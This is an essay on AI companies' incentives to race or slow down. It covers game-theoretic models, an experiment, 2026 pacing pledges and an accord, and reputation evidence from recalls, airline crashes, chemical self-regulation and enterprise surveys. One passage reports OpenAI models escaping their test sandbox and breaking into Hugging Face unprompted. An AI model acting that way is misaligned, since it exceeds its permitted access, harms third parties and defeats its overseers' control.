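Choi and colleagues give three reasons to think that a developer gains by being first: an early product collects data from its users, the developer can use its best model to help build the next one, and customers find it troublesome to switch. They also cite work suggesting that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when a model soon stops learning much from it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mostly about powerful nations, argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of being first, underestimate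 the risks and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some of what looks like a prisoner's dilemma comes from developers misjudging what they gain by racing. But a developer that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will still race.

These models also assume that companies believe the risk of disaster is real and consider at least their own share of the loss. In the first game, a company that thought speed added no danger would go fast even if this improved its chance of winning only from 50% to 51%. Two such companies would see no point in an agreement to be careful, since each would expect to earn 47.5 either way. Disbelief therefore lowers spending on safety even further, and means that ending the race would not fix the problem. In Polborn's model, a single company that cared little about the disaster could make the others loosen their restrictions.

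In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people weigh danger against what their rivals do. They had 338 people play a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move a step and a half for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

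The opponent's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and weaker evidence suggested that falling behind had the same effect. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm the patterns. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a developer can harm its rivals and everyone else. But if executives react the same way, news that a rival has shortened its testing may influence them more than a new estimate of the danger.

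## When competitors hold back without being forced

In the two-company game, both companies went fast partly because a fast winner caused a disaster only 25% of the time. If speed were more dangerous, the same two profit-seeking companies could both choose to be careful, with no law or binding agreement. This is the main theoretical reply to the critics' third premise. Rivals may still take business from a careful company, but a company has a reason not to rush if rushing is likely to destroy the prize it is competing for.

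### The same game with a higher risk

Suppose everything else in the game stays the same. A careful company still earns 47.5 on average against a careful rival and 19 against a fast one. Only a fast company's earnings change:

| Chance that a fast winner causes a disaster | Fast company earns against a careful rival | Fast company earns against a fast rival | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 37.5 | Both fast |
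| 60% | 32 | 20 | Both careful, or both fast |
| 70% | 24 | 15 | Both careful |

At a risk of 60%, each company's best choice depends on the other's. If B is careful, A earns 47.5 by being careful and only 32 by going fast. If B is fast, A earns 20 by going fast and 19 by being careful. So the companies can stay careful together or fast together, although each earns more than twice as much when both are careful. Going fast earns less than being careful once the risk exceeds about 41% if the rival is careful, or 62% if the rival is fast. At 70%, being careful therefore earns more whatever the rival does.

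When the danger is between 41% and 62%, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. At 60%, A should be careful if it sees more than a 6% chance that B will be careful too, because going fast gains A little if B also goes fast and loses it a lot if B is careful. At 45%, A would need to be about 71% sure that B will be careful. Companies therefore need much more trust in each other to hold back when the danger is high than when it is extreme.

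This restraint gives everyone else only limited protection. The companies still race when the risk of disaster is 40%. If a disaster would do 1,000 in harm to outsiders, as in the earlier example, their expected harm is 400. The companies hold back only once the danger to their own prize is large enough, which may be long after the public would have wanted them to.

### The original case for cooperation

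In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued early on that developers could escape a race to the bottom. All three worked with OpenAI at the time. They listed five things that make a company more likely to be careful: trust that others will be careful too, a large gain if everyone is, a small loss if it is careful alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a large loss if nobody is careful. In their game, a higher risk of disaster reduced the gain from exploiting a careful rival and increased the loss when nobody was careful. Liability and regulation can have the same effects.

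Askell and colleagues thought companies could keep competing on the quality of their products while maintaining a common level of safety. They also thought that treating competition as a one-time game makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish past behavior. Repeated dealings can build trust, but that trust can also collapse, since a company that sees a rival cut corners has less reason to be careful itself. OpenAI had gone further in 2018, promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

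Some of their evidence favors compulsion, however. They asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces already make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They also compared two self-regulation schemes. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

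### Keeping level with safety research

Real companies can change their pace of development at any time and watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two such companies. Safety research determines how capable an AI system can be without being dangerous. This safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies can advance at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's.

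The outcome depends on four numbers. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. The safety threshold advances at a fraction g of full speed. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever the leader is above the threshold.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and cannot keep pacing together.
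- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that both companies get when both race instead of pacing. If the risk is smaller than that, they are better off racing. The upper limit is the extra growth that one company gains by racing when its rival will race anyway. Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half. If the risk is below 5% a year, the companies race. Between 5% and 10% they may do either, and above 10% they can pace but not race forever.

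In the middle range, a company cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slowed down until a determined rival caught up would earn about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. It would have given up its lead for a short period of safety. Pacing can last if each company expects that speeding up would lead the other to speed up too. This threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

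Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model. If the safety threshold advanced at three quarters of full speed, the limits in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. At a risk of 6% a year, where either outcome was possible before, constant racing would then be ruled out. In Gan's model, by contrast, more productive safety research makes companies race faster. The results differ largely because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can avoid all risk by staying at the threshold, and faster safety research reduces the growth they give up by doing so. Gan's companies have no completely safe speed, and they gain less by waiting once safety research has removed much of the danger.

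If the leader's models start out far above the threshold, it keeps racing even when the risk is high enough that it would otherwise pace itself. Its existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so it would lose growth and still face years of risk before safety research caught up. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect restraint from an industry that has kept its models close to what safety research can handle than from one that has raced far ahead.

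The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. They would pace more readily if they also counted harm to others. With the numbers above, they would race when the risk of disaster is 4% a year, or about one in three over ten years.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers often have more capable models than the ones they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which rivals cannot see it. A company that has agreed to pace can then secretly develop at full speed. If the delay is six months and the safety threshold moves at half of full speed, the company gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Its rival can then start racing but cannot catch up.

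In the middle range of risk, the companies can keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. With α, β and g as in the example, and future profits discounted at 15% a year, they could keep pacing at a risk of 7% if the delay were no more than about 4.7 years. At a risk of 5.5%, the limit falls to about one year. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the companies are only just willing to pace. If the risk is high enough, they can pace whatever the delay, because cheating is too dangerous even if nobody sees it. If it is low enough, they race even without secrecy.

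One remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an organization such as METR, an independent group that tests AI models, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased work. A company might accept this out of self-interest, because its rivals will hold back only if they can see that it is holding back too. But the evaluators would have to tell the rivals something, since confidential reports to the company's own management would not deter cheating in this way.

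### Trusting a rival to stop

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a starker choice in *Racing to Ruin*. Each of two companies develops at full speed until it decides to stop, and it can never start again. Here the danger comes from building more powerful models, so it disappears once both companies stop. If each can immediately see the other stop, the race ends at a definite point, because once the danger is great enough, each company knows that its rival will stop if it does.

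The race may never end if news of a stop travels slowly. A company that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to a disaster until the rival notices. If the average delay is too long, neither company benefits from stopping first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay rules this out under some conditions, but each company would still rather stop second, so they wait for each other for a while and development goes somewhat further than it would have with instant news.

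Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company may be facing a rival that will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy," but a company that thinks the danger is imaginary would behave the same way. If the companies' trust in each other is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, sensible companies may stop together at once or never stop. If trust is high, two sensible companies will probably stop, because each is willing to go first.

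More transparency can make things worse at first. In one of the paper's examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. Sensible companies still stop together if news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, because the danger is too great to wait for proof. With a delay between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, waiting is less risky, so each company keeps racing until it sees the other stop, and neither does. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a sensible rival will follow almost immediately.

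This result holds only at certain levels of trust and disappears when monitoring is fast enough, so it doesn't show that AI companies should keep more secrets. However, it suggests that a weak inspection scheme could give each company an excuse to wait for the others.

The conclusions of *Racing to Ruin* also change if the danger continues after companies stop. In that case, the race depends on how fast the risk is growing, and a severe but constant risk does not restrain it. Companies that already face a high chance of ruin expect less future profit, so they have less to lose from a little more risk. The hopeful argument that greater danger produces greater caution therefore holds only if holding back makes the companies safer.

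### What people did in an experimental race

These theories assume that people respond sensibly to the size of the danger. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment mostly did not, although the payoffs gave them a strong reason to. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received 100 points, which players split if they tied. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the researchers' analysis of a simplified version with four strategies, the only equilibrium at 90% was for players to start safe and then copy their opponent, but at 60% starting unsafe was better. Real players chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%.

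A later, exploratory analysis suggests that players responded more to each other. Among players who were tied and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risk, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Even the stronger pattern does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

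An experiment like this can test a model's assumptions about how people think under competitive pressure, but it cannot measure how often AI companies cut corners. The players were individuals recruited online, and each had a single opponent whose moves they could see exactly. Companies have boards, lawyers and months to decide. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one. Still, if executives also copy their rivals, visible restraint by one company could encourage others to hold back.

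### The promises of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought it would be very hard to enforce, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

Their answers fit two different games. At a disaster risk of 25%, both companies prefer that both be careful, but each would still cheat. At 60%, neither would want to cheat if it trusted the other. A better question for a chief executive would be whether the company would stay paused once its rivals had stopped and it could safely take the lead. If it would, public statements can help, because each company mainly needs reassurance about the others. If it wouldn't, public statements won't help without enforcement.

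Such statements came in quick succession on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier," and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

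These were not commitments to any particular speed. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Altman still expected rapid progress, though slower than it could be. The most concrete promise was to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such access could reduce the secrecy that makes pacing fragile, but Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that it remains under the companies' control until they settle and publish the details.

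The chief executives also had reasons to sound cautious whatever they intended to do. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were calling for action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Amodei argued that US companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, who would otherwise overtake them.

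On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to set up four kinds of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
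- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish the audits.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by speeding up. If the accord led every company in Gan's scenario to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would also put more into capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

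A single company's restraint also reduces the risk much less than a common rule in this scenario. If one of three companies nearly stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three did the same. Rivals might even speed up in response to a slight slowdown if the prize for winning were small compared with what every company keeps by avoiding disaster.

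A fall of 18 or 21 percentage points would still be a huge benefit if the scenario were realistic. Two of Gan's assumptions also make voluntary restraint look weaker than it may be. Companies in the model lose no revenue when they take computing power away from customers, so speeding up costs them less than it would cost real companies. Each company also chooses one level of research for the whole period, so none can offer to stay slow for as long as its rivals do, which is how Fudenberg and Koh's companies sustain pacing. The accord's outside audits could support such an arrangement, but only if rivals could tell from them who was keeping to it.

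### Antitrust and the advantage to incumbents

An agreement to slow down can also run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition. Such agreements often hurt customers. Askell and colleagues point out that companies would all like to avoid a price war, but customers benefit from one. A race to cut safety, by contrast, can leave both the companies and the public worse off. But an agreement to slow down also delays better products, so under antitrust law it can look like an agreement to hold back supply.

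US law leaves some room for cooperation. According to Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, qualifying research ventures and work on industry standards come under the "rule of reason," so courts weigh their effects instead of condemning them automatically. Gan thinks standards for safety and pacing can be distinguished from agreements on prices or output. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

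Amodei wanted the government to give developers antitrust waivers. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before working on safety. Altman is right about anything a company can do alone, such as letting in evaluators or testing for longer. A shared limit on speed is legally riskier, but it reduces danger the most in Gan's model.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the waivers for a different reason. Huamani and Chan quote him as saying that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology. On this view, a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast everyone else may go. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory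 capture," meaning an attempt to get the state to write rules that favor them.

Whether joint restraint protects incumbents depends on whom it slows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader waits at the safety threshold while the company behind catches up, so the leader loses its advantage. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would have a similar effect. Expensive audits for every developer would protect incumbents, because a small company can afford them less easily than Google can. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes new companies entering the market, so the models can't be used to settle the question.

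Critics are right to be suspicious when companies ask for permission to compete less. But in these models, companies hold back voluntarily only when they expect to earn more. Evidence that pacing would benefit Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore not enough to show that the safety argument is a pretense. It would be stronger evidence if the limits they proposed restrained their smaller rivals and left their own plans unchanged.

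## Whether customers and investors reward safety

A developer could profit from safety without coordinating with its rivals if a good reputation attracted customers and investors. The critics' fourth premise is that such rewards are too small. Frazier (2026), who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, is more hopeful in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*. If two developers have similarly capable models, Frazier expects buyers, especially large corporations, to prefer the one that is demonstrably safer. Frazier thinks companies may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason, but gives no sales figures.

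The argument has four steps:

1. Buyers prefer a supplier whose models are safer.
2. They can tell which models those are.
3. They switch to that supplier or pay it more.
4. The extra profit exceeds the cost of the safety work.

Frazier adds that buyers need a real choice, and doubts that consumers have one, because OpenAI has about 60% of the consumer market. Investors could also reward safety by paying more for shares in companies they expect to have fewer accidents. The best evidence on whether customers and investors reward safety comes from older industries, where researchers have decades of accidents to study.

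### Car recalls

A carmaker that recalls a model pays for the repairs, and its customers learn that something was wrong. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, used share prices to estimate the total damage. Their method, an event study, compares a share's movement around an announcement with its normal movement, and the difference shows how much future profit investors think the company has lost. Shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, though later papers disagree about by how much. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, put that result at nearly seven times the direct cost, and Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, put it at twelve times.

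Marcus and Bromiley repeated the analysis with a somewhat different method and data. They found a similar loss over two days, but almost none after ten. Most of the effect came from two short periods in the 1970s and from Chrysler, then at risk of bankruptcy. They also doubted that managers would learn much from share prices, since a manager sees a few events at one company rather than the average of a large sample. Ford's financial officer had noticed that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it over the Pinto's fuel tank, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a lower dividend.

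Jovanovic asked whether losing a reputation is costly enough to make companies careful. In his model, buyers pay in advance, cannot see quality and learn about it only from recalls. The longer a company goes without a recall, the more it can charge and the more it has to lose. Its effort to avoid defects, in the model's units, is

effort = (v − k) + c

where v is the company's current value, k is the value it falls to after a recall, and c is the direct cost of the recall. A company with no reputation to lose makes only the effort that c justifies. Jovanovic fitted the model to makers of transportation equipment from 1978 to 2007 and estimated that reputation accounted for 8.3% of their value. Even so, the market produced only 26% of the welfare it would have if buyers could write quality into a contract. The model assumes that companies fully compensate their customers for defects, and it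 leaves out harm to strangers. Reputation therefore fell well short even without any external harm.

Investors could react to recalls because the law made defects public. From 1966, carmakers had to fix any known safety defect, and a regulator could order a recall if they didn't. Carmakers started more than 84% of recalls themselves, but the law required them to fix those defects. An AI developer, by contrast, can often correct a model's behavior without announcing that anything was wrong.

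### Airline crashes

*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) tested whether investors care who is to blame for a crash. It compared 34 fatal crashes caused by pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After a pilot-error crash, the airline's shares fell by about 2.3% in two days, a loss of $31 million in 1990 dollars, according to Rose's 1991 review, *Fear of Flying?*. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the loss. When the airline was not at fault, the estimated fall was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors do not punish blameless airlines. Rose was less sure, because a statistical test could not rule out that investors reacted to both kinds of crash the same way.

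Airline passengers soon came back after crashes. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found almost no fall in demand after crashes that happened before the government deregulated airlines in 1978. Since then, an airline lost traffic equal to 10% to 15% of one month's total after a crash, mostly within two months. That estimate comes from only 13 crashes and is barely distinguishable from zero. Rival airlines gained little or nothing. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three people who booked in the next two weeks avoided that type of plane, but bookings had nearly recovered within eight weeks.

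Rose warned against reading too much into these weak reactions. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so they may learn little about an airline from a single crash. The threat of losing customers may also work so well that airlines rarely cut corners, so researchers would seldom see customers leave. Scheraga and Ornstein were more pessimistic in *Market forces and airline safety*. They attributed the large share-price movements after accidents to short-term trading and thought these movements gave airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

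The benefits of a good reputation mostly come later, so a company short of money may neglect it. In a study of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that an increase in an airline's operating margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the next year and more than 15% fewer fatal ones. The link seemed strongest for small and mid-sized airlines and may not hold for the very largest, perhaps because they can raise money more easily. By analogy, a developer struggling to raise money would be more tempted than Google to cut corners on safety.

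The airline figures support the optimists when applied to a large developer. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, and a company that would pay only $2 billion of the harm had no financial reason to buy it. But if the company is worth $1 trillion and its shares would fall by 2.3% after the accident, its owners would lose $23 billion. Lowering the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth $230 million, more than four times the price of the safeguard. The fall might be larger after so serious an accident. But the calculation holds only if investors can tell that the developer was responsible and its managers care about a loss that may fade in days.

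After a plane crash, a government board publishes a report on the cause. Responsibility for harm involving AI is often harder to assign, including in lawsuits over AI agents. A developer can also blame the criminals who misused its model or the company that adapted it.

An accident can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. In 1979, after a DC-10 crash killed 273 people in Chicago, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every plane of that type. Shares in American Airlines, which had operated the plane that crashed, fell 5.3% on the news. Shares in other airlines that flew DC-10s fell 2.9%, while those in airlines that didn't were unaffected. The grounding may explain much of this, since an airline loses money when its planes can't fly. An accident involving one AI developer's model may likewise hurt other developers with similar models.

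### The chemical industry's shared reputation

In the 1980s Americans lost confidence in the whole chemical industry, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so no company could restore its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety program, and required all its members to adopt it. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. Members assessed their own progress and set their own targets, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

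King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the program reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the program may not have slowed its members' reductions, but there was no sign that it sped them up. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them appear to pollute more at the start.

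King and Lenox thought that some companies had used membership as a "smoke screen". A company with a bad record could join, look much like the others and escape some of the pressure to improve. A shared reputation encourages this. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, noted that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. If an AI accident cost five developers $2 billion each in lost sales, the one that caused it would bear only a fifth of their combined loss.

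Because there are so few leading AI developers, each has more reason to protect the industry's reputation than a small chemical company did. Large chemical companies and those with well-known brands were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program. But a company can protect its industry's reputation by changing public opinion instead of its own conduct.

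According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Public pressure may therefore have improved the industry as a whole, even though membership in the program did not show which companies were behaving well.

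### What business buyers look for

The AI companies' business customers say that they care about some kinds of safety more than price. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 3,003 US managers. The table gives the answers from companies with at least 5,000 employees:

| Factor in keeping or changing an AI platform | Share calling it very important |
|---|---|
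| Accuracy and quality | 78% |
| Security, privacy and data handling | 75% |
| Legal, risk and compliance requirements | 73% |
| Total cost | 52% |

The margin of error is four points, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but cost is clearly behind them. The companies' actions fit their answers. Among those that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or control of data as a major reason, and 22% gave lower cost. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* similarly found that buyers of AI agents put security credentials and ease of integration first.

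Customers should also be able to switch platforms fairly easily. Only 27% of the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey relied on a single main platform, and 36% said they might replace a platform within a year. A developer that lost these companies' trust could therefore lose their business quickly.

But "security" here mostly means protecting the buyer's own data, and "compliance" means keeping the buyer out of legal trouble. The survey had no question about how much managers would pay to prevent harm to outsiders. Its results support the view that buyers reward safety, but mainly the kind a profit-seeking company would provide anyway.

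Safeguards that protect outsiders can even drive customers away. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reported that guardrails on commercial models had prompted analysts to switch to a Chinese model. This is a single case, but Sarah Kreps feared that this kind of loss might make American companies reconsider their guardrails.

### Anthropic's growth

The evidence suggests that customers chose Anthropic mostly for the quality of its models, although people who believe that safety sells often cite the company because it has a reputation for caution and has grown very fast. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies for a16z, an investment firm that owns part of OpenAI. By January 2026, 44% of these companies used Anthropic's models in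 their operations, and Anthropic's share had grown more since May 2025 than that of any other leading developer. It was strongest in software development and data analysis, where executives consistently cited rapid improvements in the models' capabilities.

Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models, while many of OpenAI's still relied on older ones that worked well enough. This is consistent with customers choosing Anthropic for its models' ability. Trust in the leading developers had also risen. About 80% of companies were comfortable using models hosted by the developers themselves, up from about 40% in March 2024. But Wang and colleagues reported that trust had risen in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the increase does not explain why Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI.

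Safety work may produce some of the abilities that customers pay for in AI products. Customers would pay for these abilities even if they didn't care about safety, so the resulting revenue growth rewards only the safety work that improves the product.

Other advantages can matter more than ability or safety. In Morning Consult's survey, 20% of the largest companies had approved or were using Anthropic's Claude, compared with 73% for Microsoft Copilot, 47% for Google's Gemini and 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise. Most executives in the a16z survey said they preferred established suppliers when available, partly because those suppliers' products fit existing systems and are simpler to buy.

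A better test would be an event that changed a developer's reputation but left its models the same. Two events in 2026 came close.

### The Pentagon dispute and the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February did not change the quality of its models. Some customers may have admired the refusal. Others, especially those that work for the government, had a new reason to avoid the company, because the Pentagon then designated it a national security risk. Anthropic warned in its S-1, Nolan reports, that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended.

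That warning shows how a refusal on principle can count against a supplier even with buyers who care about risk. Nearly three quarters of large companies called legal, risk and compliance requirements very important, and a dispute with the government makes a supplier look worse on those requirements. The warning is not evidence that customers left, since a company about to sell shares has good reason to list anything that might go wrong.

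The two business surveys do not show the dispute's effect. The a16z survey, published before the dispute, found 44% of companies using Anthropic's models, while Morning Consult's July figure for Claude was 20%. The difference does not show that use fell, because the surveys covered different companies and asked different questions, and Morning Consult gave no earlier figure for comparison.

In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face without any employee's direction (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Chris Cagnazzi, an executive at the technology supplier Presidio, called the incident "extremely scary" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). The reputation argument predicts this kind of alarm,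 but it affects OpenAI's profits only if customers then buy less. Morning Consult conducted its survey in the same week but did not ask about the break-in.

Some of the political damage from OpenAI's accident threatened its competitors, much as Bhopal had damaged chemical companies other than Union Carbide. Many people worried that open models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can sometimes remove, would soon be able to carry out similar attacks. Within days, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies also formed an alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defense.

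Researchers cannot use share prices to study either event, as they did with airline crashes, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time. Microsoft's shares would be a poor substitute, since OpenAI is only part of what Microsoft's investors own. Records of new and canceled subscriptions would be more useful, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of the event from those of new models, price changes and, in Anthropic's case, the government's decision to stop buying.

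Anthropic's shares were trading by November, and they rose after the company held back a release. That rise may have been as short-lived as the losses after recalls that Marcus and Bromiley studied.

### Looking safe and being safe

A company can gain a good reputation by appearing safe, which may cost less than being safe. Responsible Care's codes specified which practices companies should adopt, but not how much pollution they should eliminate. An AI safety policy can have the same weakness if it lists tests and committees but leaves the developer to judge the results. Buyers comparing several such policies may struggle to tell which developers are careful.

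When accidents are rare, a clean record is only weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a major accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. After ten years, about 90% of careful developers and about 60% of careless ones would have had no major accident. If a buyer initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless, then after ten clean years the buyer would be only about 60% sure that it was careful.

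The best reply is that outsiders can make safety visible before an accident. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because federal law required plants to report their emissions. They concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate members and impose penalties. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that successful programs often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The Duke Chronicle reported that by 2002 Responsible Care had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification.

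AI has the beginnings of such a system. Frazier points to independent research on how models behave and to California's law requiring developers to disclose some safety information. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could tell buyers more if they publish results that buyers can compare across companies.

This reply concedes something to the critics, since much of the information that would let buyers reward safety comes from laws that force companies to disclose it. Still, a disclosure law demands much less than a rule about how much to spend on safety, and informed buyers' choices might be enough to make companies reduce the risks that buyers bear themselves. Those choices would do less to reduce risks to other people. A bank that knew exactly how likely each model was to help someone attack a power grid might still choose the one that was best at processing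 loans.

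## Whether the need to recruit and keep researchers raises safety spending

A bank choosing a chatbot has little reason to care whether the developer's models harm strangers, but some of the people who build the models care a great deal. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and developers compete hard to hire them. If enough of these people object to working for a careless company, that company must pay them more or lose them to a rival.

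In the earlier example, a profit-seeking company declined a $50 million safeguard because it cost $30 million more than it would save the company on average. Now suppose some of its researchers would quit over that refusal, and replacing each with someone equally good would cost an extra $1 million. If more than 30 would quit, the company would buy the safeguard. Its owners would still care only about profit, but the cost of replacing staff would lead them to take some of the harm to outsiders into account.

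The need to recruit and keep researchers can raise safety spending only if enough of them care about safety to be expensive to replace, can see what the company does, and have somewhere better to go. Employees see more than customers do, though a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that safety work there was so divided up that they could "never really tell what we had promised" or whether the company had done it. Moving can also be hard. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were trying to hold on to elite researchers with enormous pay and strict noncompetes, which bar people from joining a rival for a time.

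### What the hiring figures show

The most widely cited figures come from a venture capital firm, SignalFire (2025). They follow people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and give the share still at the same company two years later:

| Company | Share still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
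| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

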